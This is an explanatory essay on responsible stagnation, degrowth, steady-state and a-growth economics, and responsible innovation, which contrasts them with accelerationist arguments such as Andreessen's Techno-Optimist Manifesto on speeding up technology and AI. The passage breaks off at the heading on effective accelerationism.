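# Responsible stagnation and degrowth: the case for slowing or redirecting technology, and its bearing on AI

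## What do growth, stagnation and degrowth mean?

Responsible stagnation is the idea, from research on science and innovation policy, that deliberately slowing, changing or stopping a line of innovation can be the responsible choice. Degrowth is the broader claim that rich countries should produce and consume less to stay within ecological limits. Accelerationists oppose both. They see faster technology and faster growth as the remedy for most human problems and argue that delay leads to avoidable deaths. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides use a few words differently.

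### Growth, throughput and stagnation

Economic growth is a yearly rise in gross domestic product (GDP), the money value of the goods and services a country produces. Because growth compounds, a country whose GDP rises 2% a year after inflation doubles its output in 35 years and increases it about sevenfold in a century. At 0.5% a year, doubling takes about 139 years.

In the Solow–Swan model, the usual starting point for theories of long-run growth, growth comes either from more capital (machines, buildings, roads) or from technological progress. Economists define technological progress narrowly, as getting more output from the same inputs or the same output from fewer. De Saille and Medvecky (2016) point out in *Innovation for a steady state*, the paper that made the case for responsible stagnation, that progress in this sense doesn't require a new gadget, or even a sale.

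Throughput is the physical quantity of energy and materials an economy takes from nature and returns as waste. The American economist Herman Daly (2008), in *Towards A Steady-State Economy*, complained that economists had studied the economy's circulation and neglected its digestion. In his example of a fleet of 1,000 cars, factories must build 100 a year to maintain the fleet if each car lasts ten years. If each lasts twenty, they need to build only 50, and people get the same driving from half the throughput. But GDP falls because factories build fewer cars, unless buyers pay twice as much for the durable ones.

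Economic stagnation is a long period of very slow growth. A stagnating economy still gets slightly larger, whereas in a recession output falls.

Stagnation of innovation is harder to define. An invention is a new thing or method, while innovation is the process by which people adopt and spread something new. In much policy writing, "innovation" means only bringing new products to market. The broader meaning also includes things that aren't products for sale, such as civil partnership in British law and Freecycle, an online network whose members give away things they no longer want.

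If innovation is defined broadly, as thinking up new things and passing them on, it hardly ever stagnates, because people never stop doing this. De Saille and Medvecky accept that "responsible stagnation" would then be an empty phrase. The phrase is meaningful only for market innovation. A society can decide to slow or stop one line of new products while people go on inventing. The economy as a whole need not stagnate either, although the effect of any one halt on total output is very hard to predict.

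### Early doubts about growth

Economists expected growth to end long before anyone proposed ending it on purpose. Adam Smith assumed that most people would then have little to live on. John Stuart Mill disagreed. In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he wrote that a "stationary state", in which capital and population stop increasing, would be "a very considerable improvement on our present condition". He thought the richest countries were always close to this state, and that only new inventions and the export of capital kept them out of it. In his view, rich nations needed better distribution more than they needed more production, and he suggested limits on how much any one person could inherit, along with restraint on population. He thought culture and morals could keep improving, and that machines, which he doubted had yet lightened anyone's daily work, might finally shorten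 it. But he also thought that a country should not fall far behind its neighbours in production, for the sake of its independence.

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) modelled how population, food, industry, natural resources and pollution would interact up to 2100. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote the report for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, industrialists and officials. The team concluded that if trends continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and the most likely result was a sudden, uncontrollable fall in population and industrial capacity. In the standard run, industry took a growing share of the resource flow until depletion brought down the industrial base, then services and food, and finally population. When the team doubled the resources in the model, collapse came later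 and was caused by pollution.

The team also thought people could avoid this by holding population and capital constant, with births, deaths, investment and wear all as low as possible. They wrote that such an equilibrium "does not mean stagnation" and would need inventions such as better recycling, solar power, and products that last longer and are easier to repair.

Many economists replied that scarcity raises prices, and that high prices prompt people to invent and find substitutes. Falling commodity prices in the late twentieth century seemed to support them. In the review *Post-growth*, Kallis, Hickel and colleagues (2025), who are prominent advocates, answer that the standard run projected no scarcity before the 2010s and that resource prices have risen since the 2000s. They also grant that the dispute remains open and that such models can miss breakthroughs prompted by high prices.

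The Romanian-born economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen went further than the MIT team. He did not believe that even a stable economy could last, because a constant rate of use eventually exhausts a finite stock of fuel and ore. His 1975 article "Energy and Economic Myths" has a section headed "The steady state: a topical mirage". Jacques Grinevald and Ivo Rens published a French translation in 1979, and according to a 2016 post on the economics blog EconoSpeak, the word *décroissance* (literally, decrease) first appears in the text of the translation in that section. Their collection of Georgescu-Roegen's work, *La décroissance*, originally had a longer title meaning "Tomorrow, degrowth".

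Daly, who had studied under Georgescu-Roegen, kept the idea of a steady state and turned it into a programme. He defined it as an economy with constant population and capital, and with throughput low enough for ecosystems to supply the materials and absorb the waste. In practice he preferred to fix the throughput, for example by auctioning a limited number of permits to extract fossil fuels, and to let population and capital settle at whatever size that throughput could support. Daly insisted that a steady-state economy differs from a failed growth economy, as a helicopter designed to hover differs from an aeroplane that crashes when it tries to.

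The degrowth movement is younger and began in France. The economist Timothée Parrique (2025), in *A response to the Financial Times*, dates the term to the early 2000s, while acknowledging its debt to the critics of the 1970s. The early formula, from 2002, was *décroissance soutenable et conviviale*, sustainable and convivial degrowth. Serge Latouche, an economist who wrote of the "tyranny of growth", became the movement's best-known French voice. Parrique (2025), though an ally, complains in *Réponse à Serge Latouche* that Latouche's work is imprecise about what should shrink, by how much and how.

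### Four positions on one growing country

Absolute decoupling means that environmental impact falls while GDP rises, as when a rich country's GDP grows 2% in a year and its greenhouse gas emissions fall 3%. In relative decoupling, impact still grows, but more slowly than GDP. The country in this example has to cut its emissions per unit of GDP by about 4.9%, whereas a 3% cut would have been enough if GDP had stayed flat. Supporters of green growth would call the year a success, though whether such cuts can happen fast enough is an empirical question. Critics of growth disagree among themselves about how to judge such a year.

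A steady-state economist looks at throughput, of which emissions are only one part. If the country burned less coal but mined more metal and felled more timber, a steady-state economist would count it as still expanding. If its total throughput held constant at a sustainable level, Daly would not have objected to the 2%. He wanted that kind of improvement "pushed as far as it will go", but he doubted it would go very far, since even information technology has a substantial physical base, and people who earn their living from it still spend most of their income on cars, houses and trips.

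An advocate of degrowth would ask whether the 3% is enough to bring the country back within ecological limits when its imports are included and water, land and materials are counted as well as carbon. If not, they would argue, the country should cut its most damaging and least necessary production and accept that GDP will fall as a result.

A-growth means indifference to GDP. In *Environment versus growth*, the environmental economist Jeroen van den Bergh (2010) would leave the 2% out of the assessment. He wants strict environmental policy, above all prices that reflect pollution, and thinks that whether GDP then rises or falls "should be irrelevant", because GDP per head is a poor measure of welfare. This differs from degrowth because he objects to making either a smaller or a larger economy the target. In *Agrowth instead of anti- and pro-growth*, van den Bergh (2018) recommends a-growth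 partly as a way to make the debate over growth less polarised.

Kallis and colleagues use "post-growth" as an umbrella term for steady-state economics, degrowth, and "doughnut" and wellbeing economics, which aim to satisfy everyone's basic needs within planetary limits. All of these drop GDP growth as an objective. A post-growth advocate would ask what happens to the country's jobs, pensions and public services if the 2% growth stops, and would redesign them so that they no longer depend on it. Parrique (2025), however, in *A response to Daniel Susskind*, reserves "objection to growth" for the critique, "degrowth" for the transition and "post-growth" for the society at the end of it.

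### What 115 definitions of degrowth have in common

Van den Bergh (2010) complained that degrowth had at least five meanings: falling GDP, lower consumption, shorter working hours, a radical change of the economy, or a smaller physical scale. To clarify the term, Parrique (2025), in *Defining degrowth*, gathered 115 definitions in English and French, published between 2006 and 2024, and left out those that describe degrowth only as a philosophy or paradigm.

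The definitions share less vocabulary than one might expect. "Downscaling", the most common word for the central idea, occurs in 33 of them, "equitable" in 34 and "wellbeing" in 36. Twenty-seven specify that rich countries or regions should shrink, and twelve that the process ends in a steady state. Parrique still finds the underlying idea fairly consistent, and defines degrowth as "a downscaling of production and consumption to reduce ecological footprints", planned democratically and carried out fairly, while securing wellbeing.

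The downscaling applies to the economy as a whole, so some sectors can expand as long as others shrink by more. Because its purpose is to reduce footprints, it should be selective. In France, early candidates are cars and cattle, which together cause about 26% of territorial emissions. Democratic planning means that people stop flying, for example, because they choose to and not because they can no longer afford the ticket. Fairness means that the largest cuts fall on those who consume the most, both within and between countries.

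Parrique deliberately uses the modest verb "securing" for wellbeing because he does not want to promise too much from a shrinking economy. He cites an estimate that 60% of total French household income would have covered the minimum needs of the whole population in 2013. In theory, France could have given up the other 40%, provided it shared out the rest equitably. But nobody would then have had much more than the minimum, and the average household would have been much poorer.

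Parrique's definition is better read as an advocate's careful proposal for how people should use the word "degrowth". He criticises most of the 115 definitions as unclear or incomplete, and he does not present his own as an average of them. The paper is a first draft.

### Why degrowth is not a recession

Parrique says degrowth would reduce GDP, because GDP estimates total output and total output would be smaller. Kallis and colleagues treat lower GDP as a probable outcome, never a goal. A degrowth transition and a recession would look much the same on a chart of GDP, and Parrique concedes that a definition like "consume less and produce less" does not distinguish the two.

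Degrowth is a deliberate cut in the output of particular goods while protecting people on low incomes. A recession, by contrast, is unexpected and hits clean and dirty industries alike. Van den Bergh warns that it can even leave an economy dirtier if firms put off investing in clean technology or switch to cheaper, more polluting methods. Parrique compares degrowth to a diet and a recession to an amputation, since both cause weight loss. He also distinguishes degrowth from a pandemic lockdown, because a lockdown is not selective.

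The distinction is sound as a matter of meaning, but whether any real policy would achieve degrowth's aims has to be argued separately. Parrique treats fairness, democracy, sustainability and wellbeing as necessary features of degrowth. He therefore tells critics that degrowth cannot condemn people to poverty, because its design protects them. If a government attempted degrowth, misjudged, and left the poor worse off, then by this definition it would not have carried out degrowth, and its failure would not count against the idea.

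### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, which features in debates about both growth and technology, is the rule that serious possible harm can justify protective action before there is full proof. A regulator who applies it may restrict a chemical on reasonable suspicion, before studies have settled whether it is harmful. De Saille and Medvecky note that the principle has the force of law in the European Union. The EU's treaties make it a basis of environmental policy, and the European Commission set out its approach in a communication of 2000, COM(2000) 1. The principle does not specify how serious the harm must be or how strong the suspicion, so officials who accept it can still disagree about how to apply it.

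Responsible innovation is a policy approach that asks researchers and funders to anticipate harms, reflect, involve the public and respond. Much of its concern with unforeseeable harm comes from the precautionary principle. Critics of growth reason similarly. Kallis and colleagues report that, because estimates of the cost of environmental damage are very uncertain, many sustainability scientists start from planetary boundaries, which are estimates of how far people can safely disturb natural systems such as the climate and fresh water. These scientists treat staying within the boundaries as a precautionary objective, and only then ask whether an economy can keep growing inside them.

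## What is responsible stagnation?

A regulator who applies the precautionary principle usually judges a particular product or chemical. The researchers who developed responsible innovation wanted people to ask about harm earlier, while scientists were still choosing what to work on. One reason is Collingridge's control dilemma. When a technology is young, people can still change its course, but they can't tell where it will lead. By the time they can see its effects, they depend on it too much to change it easily. The physicist Richard Jones uses the motor car as an example in *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation*, a Soft Machines blog post based on a lecture he gave in 2014. The car's drawbacks are obvious now, but probably nobody could have predicted them when cars were new, and societies have since come to rely on it.

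### Responsible innovation and its matrix

Writing for the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, Richard Owen, Jack Stilgoe and Phil Macnaghten defined responsible innovation as a promise to look after the future through "collective stewardship" of research today. Stilgoe thought discussions of responsibility focused too much on individual scientists and too little on the systems they work in. According to a summary by Fondazione Bassetti (2013), an Italian foundation that promotes responsible innovation, he wanted scientists to "imagine, in conversation with society, different possibilities".

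British nanotechnology was an early trial. Around 2003, scientists feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. Britain's national academies of science and engineering recommended holding a debate early enough to inform decisions, and between 2005 and 2008 charities, government and research councils ran a series of public discussions. Jones, who works in nanotechnology, thinks these improved some funding decisions and spared the field an argument as bitter as the one over crops. De Saille and Medvecky add that nanomaterials then entered the market, especially in cosmetics, with little opposition. They also mention another possible explanation for this, which is that most shoppers don't know the materials are there because products aren't labelled.

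The European Union (EU) adopted the approach as "responsible research and innovation" and built it into Horizon 2020, the research programme it launched in 2014. René von Schomberg, whose definition many EU documents follow, described a process in which scientists and society become "mutually responsive" so that innovation and "its marketable products" are ethically acceptable, sustainable and desirable. He described four ways innovation becomes irresponsible. Developers may push a technology without reflection, as with genetically modified crops in Europe, or neglect basic ethical principles, as with electronic patient records in the Netherlands. Politicians may want to be seen to act, which he thought explained much of airport security. People may fail to take precautions, as they did with asbestos.

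Advocates often introduce responsible stagnation with a two-by-two matrix of responsible versus irresponsible and innovation versus stagnation. Examples from this literature easily fill three of the quadrants.

| | Innovation | Stagnation |
|---|---|---|
| **Responsible** | Public debate on nanotechnology before most products existed | |
| **Irresponsible** | Asbestos | Falling research spending on energy during a climate crisis |

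In a 2013 foreword, Stilgoe asked who "would wave a flag for irresponsible stagnation". De Saille and Medvecky agree that nobody would. But the question reassures readers that critics of reckless innovation don't oppose innovation itself, and it leaves the top right quadrant out of the discussion. De Saille and Medvecky suspect that people avoided that quadrant because the word "stagnation" has bad associations in both economics and technology.

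David Guston briefly discussed the empty quadrant in a 2015 editorial in the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*. He sketched the case that innovation had helped push humanity past planetary limits, and that people should therefore stop depending on innovation and growth to get what they want. But he argued that any such change would itself need new knowledge and new social and technological innovation at every step.

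### The argument for filling the empty quadrant

In their 2016 paper, De Saille and Medvecky start from Guston's difficulty. They apply "stagnation" only to market innovation, so a society that slows one kind of product can still come up with the new arrangements Guston had in mind.

De Saille and Medvecky mainly object to the way European policy ties responsible innovation to growth. In 1995 the European Commission worried that Europe was good at science but bad at turning it into products that could compete with American and Japanese ones. By 2010, with the continent in economic crisis, it was presenting innovation as the driver of growth, and Horizon 2020 was part of that policy. De Saille and Medvecky infer that within such a programme an innovation has to raise GDP to be responsible. A washing machine that lasts twice as long would then count as irresponsible if people bought fewer machines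 and GDP fell, even if the public helped shape the project, it saved energy and materials, and poor households benefited as much as rich ones. They call this a "perverse corollary".

This conclusion doesn't follow, because a funder can want growth from a whole programme without demanding it from each project. It could pay for the long-lived washing machine while other grants bring in the sales. De Saille and Medvecky are more convincing about the pressure on researchers, who had to show both that their work was responsible and that someone could commercialise it. They also fear that responsible innovation could speed up risky technologies. A company that can say it considered the harms early in the research may get its product to market before opponents have organised.

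They therefore propose to make slowing, changing or stopping a line of market innovation a legitimate result of the process. If a team has to anticipate harm and respond to it, the team must be free to decide against the work. They draw on the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who thought it obvious that people should slow an undirected change, where they can, if it is going too fast for a community's welfare. They also list cases in which scientists or governments paused or restricted one line of research while the wider field carried on, such as the pause on recombinant DNA research in the 1970s and the prohibition of human reproductive cloning.

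This part of the argument doesn't depend on any view about growth. Someone who wants GDP to rise as fast as possible could still accept that a particular product should be stopped. The claim about growth matters when stopping a product would lower GDP, because an official who treats lost GDP as a harm in itself will stop fewer products than one who doesn't.

### Freecycle, benefit corporations and Patagonia

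Freecycle, the network for giving things away, shows how an innovation can reduce sales. When a member gets a free sofa from a neighbour instead of buying a new one, GDP is slightly lower, although both households are better off. De Saille and Medvecky say that the effect on GDP is negligible while Freecycle remains a niche activity, but that it might not be if giving things away became as common as recycling. Freecycle is a better example of the problem with GDP than of responsible stagnation, because its founders added something new rather than stopping anything, and any slowing of the retail trade was a side effect.

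Benefit corporations are companies whose legal form lets them pursue goals other than profit. De Saille and Medvecky argue that managers of ordinary companies often can't make beneficial but expensive decisions, because they have to put shareholders' returns first. In a benefit corporation they must also consider workers, the community and the environment. Investors can't sue over an ethical decision that reduced their returns, but they can sue if the company neglects its social purpose. Managers can therefore choose restraint, though the legal form doesn't guarantee that they will. Maryland passed the first such law in 2010, and by 2015 there were about 2,100 of these companies in the United States.

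Patagonia, an American outdoor clothing company, did choose it in some cases. When it switched to organic cotton, it feared that the higher cost would put it out of business. It phased out conventional cotton over two years to avoid a shock to its old suppliers, raised prices modestly, and accepted a smaller range and thinner margins. It also stopped selling some lucrative goods because they did too much environmental damage. On the day after Thanksgiving in 2011, when American shops hold their biggest sales, it ran newspaper advertisements that described the water and carbon behind one of its most popular jackets and urged people not to buy what they didn't need.

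The company has been wary of growth since the 1991 recession, when its creditors called in their loans and almost bankrupted it. De Saille and Medvecky describe its business model as a-growth, yet its profits grew, and by 2015 it was worth more than $700 million. They present this as good news, since it shows that a company can put social and environmental concerns first and survive.

Patagonia's example is weaker evidence that restraint reduces consumption. If customers bought one Patagonia jacket in place of three cheap ones, throughput fell. If they bought from Patagonia instead of a rival, throughput may have fallen a little because of the recycled fabric. If the advertisement simply made the brand more attractive, throughput may have risen. The company's profits are consistent with all three outcomes. De Saille and Medvecky also concede that Patagonia has unusual leeway, because its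 customers care about the environment and its competitors compete on sustainability. A maker of cheap school shoes would find its approach harder to copy.

Small alternatives also have trouble spreading. In the panel discussion *Rethinking Innovation for a Post-growth Society* (Sharma, Jiménez and colleagues, 2025), Andrea Jiménez observes that innovations outside the logic of growth already exist under many names. They tend to remain small pilots with little support, or others absorb them and change them while trying to scale them up. She thinks it is more useful to ask what institutions they would need to thrive.

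### What the 2020 book and the "well-up" paper add

De Saille and Medvecky later formed the Fourth Quadrant Research Network with colleagues in economics, innovation studies and related fields. De Saille's *The Fourth Quadrant Research Project (4QRP)* gives the project's thesis that responsible innovation could keep its promise only in an economy that accepts planetary limits. The network's book, *Responsibility Beyond Growth: A Case for Responsible Stagnation*, appeared in 2020. Owen, who had helped define responsible innovation, wrote in its *Foreword* (2020) that his own version had always been critical of its economic context, but that this book "goes further" because its authors had concluded that innovation was trapped in serving an unsustainable economy.

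The book's economic position is a-growth, which means policymakers should stop using GDP as the test of success but need not end markets or growth. For its ethical position, Medvecky draws on the ethics of care, a school of moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on one another. He concludes that decisions about new technology should go slowly enough for everyone to be heard. Other chapters deal with innovation for social needs and the obstacles facing well-meaning companies. Mario Pansera and his co-authors warn against exporting responsible stagnation unchanged to poorer countries, where "responsible" may mean something else. In their 2016 paper, de Saille and Medvecky likewise accept that stagnation would be a disaster wherever most people's basic needs are unmet.

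De Saille sets out five principles in the introduction: responsible stagnation is a "pool of great ideas" and a "particular configuration for change", in which "ethics matters", and it calls for "restraint" and for "living gently". Only restraint has much to do with slowing anything down. In the book's last part, de Saille, Medvecky and colleagues (2021) report in *Responsibility in the Fourth Quadrant* that the empty quadrant turned out to be "full of innovation", and they offer "a compass" in place of practical recommendations. By then the term covers nearly any innovation whose purpose isn't growth. It is more attractive but much vaguer than the 2016 question of when to stop a particular line of products.

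Albertson, de Saille and colleagues (2021), in *An RRI for the present moment*, come closer to a usable test. They start from secular stagnation, the long period of little or no growth that some economists think rich countries have entered. They want a form of responsible innovation that works without growth, though they don't oppose growth itself. Their principle of "well-up" innovation draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are justified only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Well-up innovation reverses "trickle-down", the idea that wealth gained at the top eventually reaches everyone else.

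Their most important question is how an innovation harms and benefits the most vulnerable people, compared with existing innovations and other uses of the same resources. The next is whether it gives those people more control over their lives. Wonga, a British online lender that Jones discusses, offered short-term loans around the clock using an automated credit check. Some borrowers presumably needed money that no bank would lend them. But the company later agreed with the regulator to write off £220 million of loans to people who couldn't afford them. Wonga did badly on both questions, because it harmed poor borrowers and debt reduced their control over their lives. An assessor who had asked these questions in advance might have required affordability checks before the company expanded.

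Albertson and colleagues' own example, the COVID-19 vaccination programmes, is less apt. Many countries put elderly people and front-line health workers ahead of the richest, but that is a rule for distributing an existing product, and it doesn't help decide whether to develop one. The vaccines also came from exceptionally fast research, which suggests that the most vulnerable sometimes need innovation to speed up.

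### Jones's case that too little innovation is the greater danger

Jones made that argument at length on Soft Machines. He accepts that innovation can be irresponsible, but he thinks people who want to stop innovating and share out what they already have are too optimistic. He argues that humanity depends on technology to survive and can't keep relying on the technology it has.

Jones's main example is the Haber–Bosch process, which uses a great deal of fossil energy to turn nitrogen from the air into fertiliser. A tonne of English winter wheat takes about 20 kg of nitrogen from artificial fertiliser, and making that fertiliser uses about 13 kg of oil. He cites the energy scholar Vaclav Smil's estimate that more than half the world's population would starve without the process. Stopping isn't possible and carrying on as before heats the planet, so the remaining option is to develop replacements.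 In 2014 Jones saw little sign that this was happening fast enough. Energy research had collapsed around the world after governments opened energy markets to competition. In medicine, the cost of developing a new drug had doubled every nine years for six decades and had passed $1 billion around 2000.

He explains this by dividing technology into digital, material and biological realms. Digital innovation is fast because a few engineers with cheap hardware can start a global business. New materials and energy sources take years of heavy investment. Biological innovation is harder still, because living things are complex and adapt to what people do to them, as bacteria do to antibiotics. In his view, markets are good at steady improvement, but the great changes of the twentieth century depended on monopolies, cartels or governments, often with war in mind. So a country can produce many new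 apps and still lack the innovation it needs.

Jones still holds much of this view. In his review of the year (Soft Machines, 2025), he estimated that Britain was about 30% worse off per head than it would have been if the pre-2008 trend had continued, and he traced the country's political and economic troubles to weak productivity. In 2014 the government planned 18 gigawatts of new nuclear power, but by the end of 2025 none was running and only 3.2 gigawatts were under construction. He thinks removing regulatory barriers would help but wouldn't be enough, because the country has to regain the ability to build reactors.

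Jones's examples are cases of irresponsible stagnation, so they don't refute the responsible kind. Nobody weighed the harms and then decided to leave Britain short of reactors. De Saille and Medvecky cite Jones with approval and say that failing to innovate could be hugely irresponsible. Jones also gives responsible stagnation some support when he describes "technoscience bubbles", in which enthusiasts, investors and funders inflate one another's hopes for a field. He regrets that the money did not pay for better innovation. On that view, slowing a bubble would free money to speed up other work.

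That only works if the money and people move to the alternatives. Halting payday lending doesn't train nuclear engineers, and investors who can't put their money into one app will probably look for another. Someone has to fund the alternatives, so a government serious about responsible stagnation would also need an active industrial policy. This reply also leaves out Jones's view that slow productivity growth directly holds down pay and public spending. An a-growth government would have to make up for those losses in some other way.

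Dale Carrico, a critic of technology culture, criticized Jones on different grounds in Amor Mundi's *Against Innovation* (2014). He argued that living people never stop innovating, and that "stagnation" is mostly a word established elites use for change they don't like. He thought regulation might spur a different kind of innovation. He suggested naming the problems, such as carbon pollution, and dropping the word "innovation".

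Jones agreed that people always innovate, but he worried about the absence of "innovation that requires large scale collective action". He wrote from Sheffield, whose steel industry had shrunk partly because of political choices and partly because its firms were inward-looking and short of capital. Japanese steelmakers had meanwhile learned to make stronger steel that was easier to press, and carmakers used it to build lighter cars that burned less fuel. In this example, Sheffield stagnated and lost its secure skilled jobs, while innovation in Japan also reduced the fuel each car used. Carrico's advice to name the problem still seems right, but it applies to both sides, because "too little innovation" is as vague a complaint as "too much".

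### Does the term add anything to selective regulation?

Reviewers liked the 2020 book's aims better than its title. A reviewer for the Fondazione Bassetti thought that "stagnation" suggests hopelessness, poverty and neglect to ordinary readers, and so misleads them about the book's aims. The authors reply that the world economy has been stagnating for decades, and that they are asking how to behave responsibly in that situation. This explains the word but changes its meaning, because in the 2016 paper stagnation was something people might choose for one line of products, while in the book it is a condition the whole economy is already in.

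Ruth Falkenberg, who reviewed the book in *Science & Technology Studies* in 2021, asked whether the authors weren't simply widening the idea of responsible innovation. She was surprised that they hardly engaged with the literature on degrowth, which deals with questions they leave open, such as the role of the state and what kind of economy could sustain their proposals. She also doubted that a-growth was consistent with their belief in a "necessary reduction in material consumption". If GDP can't be decoupled from environmental damage, cutting the damage means shrinking the economy, so anyone who wants to cut it can't be neutral about growth.

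An a-growth economist could answer that neutrality is about goals. Someone who diets for their heart may be sure they will lose weight without caring about it. But a government that expects GDP to fall has to prepare for lost tax revenue and jobs, whatever its goals, so Falkenberg's objection still matters in practice. The objection depends on whether decoupling can go far enough.

De Saille and Medvecky (2016) themselves suggested that the matrix might have to be dropped entirely, because it sets innovation and stagnation against each other when a fairer and more sustainable society would need both. Without the matrix, though, "responsible stagnation" loses the contrast that gave it meaning. Pansera, one of the book's authors, has since made the case without "stagnation" in his title. In *Innovation beyond growth* (2025), he, Lloveras and Fressoli call for new narratives that separate innovation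 from growth.

Governments already use regulation to ban asbestos, hold back medicines until trials are complete and restrict payday loans. Responsible stagnation can also question whether a product is worth making before it is funded. Suppose a research council receives a proposal for cheap disposable sensors in food packaging. A safety regulator would later check whether the sensors were toxic, and a funder with a growth target would count the expected sales in their favour, but neither would necessarily ask whether the sensors were worth the waste. Under de Saille and Medvecky's approach, the council could ask that at the start and refuse the grant or request a reusable design, without treating the lost sales as a reason to approve it.

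Responsible stagnation extends selective restraint to research funding, before there is a product to regulate, and to voluntary decisions by companies like Patagonia. It also drops the requirement that an innovation contribute to GDP. Both additions are modest, and a regulator who already weighs environmental and social harms properly would often reach the same decisions.

Responsible stagnation lacks a rule for deciding which technologies to halt. De Saille and Medvecky say "reasonable concerns" are enough to justify a halt, but they don't say how serious a concern has to be, who decides, or what would allow the work to resume. Jones thinks the most powerful criticism of responsible innovation comes from followers of the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argue that nobody can know in advance which innovations people will value, and that only the market can gather the knowledge scattered among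 millions of buyers. This criticism applies more strongly to halting a technology than to guiding one, because a committee that stops a product early never finds out what it was worth.

Jones replies that markets count people's wishes in proportion to their money, so they neglect tropical diseases and cater for private space travel. This is a good reason not to leave the choice to buyers alone, but it doesn't show that a research council or a public meeting would choose better. The public discussions on nanotechnology are among the best evidence available, and they influenced which projects received money but didn't have to stop a profitable product.

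## What do accelerationists argue, and what policies follow?

Hayek's followers doubt that any committee can tell in advance which innovations people will value. Accelerationists go further, arguing that slowing a technology leads to losses of income and life that committees rarely count, and that governments should usually leave inventors and their customers alone.

### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

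The best-known version of the case comes from Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Marc Andreessen is a Californian venture capitalist whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI. He wrote the manifesto as a long run of short declarations, most of them beginning "We believe", but they add up to an argument:

1. Almost everything people value depends on economic growth. People in a society that stops growing end up fighting over shares of what they already have.
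2. Growth has only three sources, which are more people, more use of natural resources, and better technology.
3. Rich countries are losing population, and resource use has sharp limits, so only technology can keep growth going for good.
4. Technology advances best in free markets, because buyers and sellers each hold a small part of the relevant knowledge and no planner can collect it all.
5. AI adds to the intelligence available for solving problems, so it speeds up progress in every other field.
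6. People should therefore deliberately speed up technology, and AI above all.

Andreessen agrees with critics of growth that people can't use ever more natural resources, but he expects technology to get around this limit by making more from less. He makes an exception for energy. He wants everyone to have as much as people in rich countries use now, and then a thousand times more, from nuclear fission and eventually fusion.

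The thousandfold figure can't be meant for Earth. An average American uses energy at a rate of about 9 kilowatts. If eight billion people used a thousand times that, they would release about 72,000 terawatts of heat, more than half of what the Earth absorbs from the sun. Carbon-free reactors wouldn't avoid this, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Andreessen's point is much stronger at ordinary scales, because nuclear plants could have replaced a great deal of coal.

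Marc Andreessen thinks AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and he calls deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. They include "sustainability", "tech ethics", the precautionary principle and "de-growth", which he describes as a nihilistic wish for fewer people and less energy.

Few degrowth advocates would accept this description, since they define degrowth as securing wellbeing while production shrinks. Andreessen can fairly predict that they would fail, but that is different from saying they want people to suffer. He also claims that the precautionary principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power. Historians usually trace it to West German environmental policy in the 1970s, where air pollution was a central concern.

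### The economics behind the manifesto

The claim that long-run growth depends on technology is standard economics, as James Pethokoukis, an American writer on economic policy, points out in *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics* (2023). A farm worker's first tractor raises output greatly, while a fifth adds almost nothing. A country therefore needs better machines and methods to keep growing, because adding more of the same machines eventually stops helping.

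Ideas make this possible because they are what economists call non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Every factory in the world can use the same vaccine recipe at once, while only one farmer can drive a tractor at a time. The American economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this property in 1990. One consequence is that a larger population can be more prosperous, because it produces more ideas that everyone can use.

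A larger population also has to share a fixed stock of land and minerals. Eden and Kuruc, in *The long run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, find that the benefit of extra innovation outweighs this effect. They point out that natural resources earn less than 5% of the world's income, and that this share hasn't trended up or down in half a century, although the population doubled. But their measure covers fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture. Nobody owns the atmosphere or collects rent on it, so the share doesn't reflect the value of a stable climate or the damage to it.

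Accelerationists often cite prices too. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would get cheaper over ten years, and Simon won. In *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw*, Jason Crawford, a writer who promotes the study of progress, draws the lesson that people should fear stagnation more than depletion. In a debate at Cato Unbound, a libertarian think tank's forum, one critic largely accepted the story of the bet but objected that prices mostly reflect what investors believe about the future, and investors can be wrong.

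Andreessen says innovators capture only about 2% of the value their technology creates and the rest goes to society, so he concludes that innovation is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". The 2% figure matches research by the economist William Nordhaus. He estimated in 2004 that innovators in the American economy outside farming kept about 2.2% of the gains from new technology between 1948 and 2001, and that consumers got most of the rest through lower prices. But this is an average, inferred from profits and productivity across the economy, and a firm with a strong patent or a near-monopoly may keep far more.

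The 2% figure also suggests that markets left alone will produce too few new ideas, a conclusion Andreessen doesn't draw. If inventors keep so little of the value they create, they will invest too little in research. This is economists' standard argument for public funding of science. Pethokoukis accepts it and supports a large government role in the basic research that businesses neglect.

Compounding does the rest of the work. Suppose average income in a country is $40,000 and grows in one of three ways:

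| Growth in income per person | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | $48,800 | $107,700 |
| 1% a year | $44,200 | $65,800 |
| 1% for five years, then 2% | $46,400 | $102,500 |

In a country with an average income of $40,000, growing at 2% a year instead of 1% adds only $400 a head in the first year. After 50 years the difference is about $42,000 a head, more than the starting income. This is why accelerationists treat slow growth as a disaster that nobody notices, and why they are frustrated by people who see a percentage point as a detail.

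As the last row shows, a five-year slowdown leaves people about 5% poorer than they would have been, compared with 39% for a permanent one. Even 5% overstates the loss from most halts, because stopping one line of products rarely halves a country's growth. Anyone who uses compounding to argue against a particular halt has to show that it would permanently lower the growth rate, not just postpone some gains. That argument is strongest for AI, because if AI speeds up research in every field, losing it could slow growth itself. The argument is much weaker for packaging or payday loans.

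Deaths caused by delaying a technology matter even if the harm doesn't compound. If a medicine that would save 10,000 people a year arrives five years late, 50,000 people die who might have lived. This part of the accelerationist case holds even for someone who doesn't care about GDP, and people who propose a pause should have to estimate how many deaths it would cause.

### Effective accelerationism

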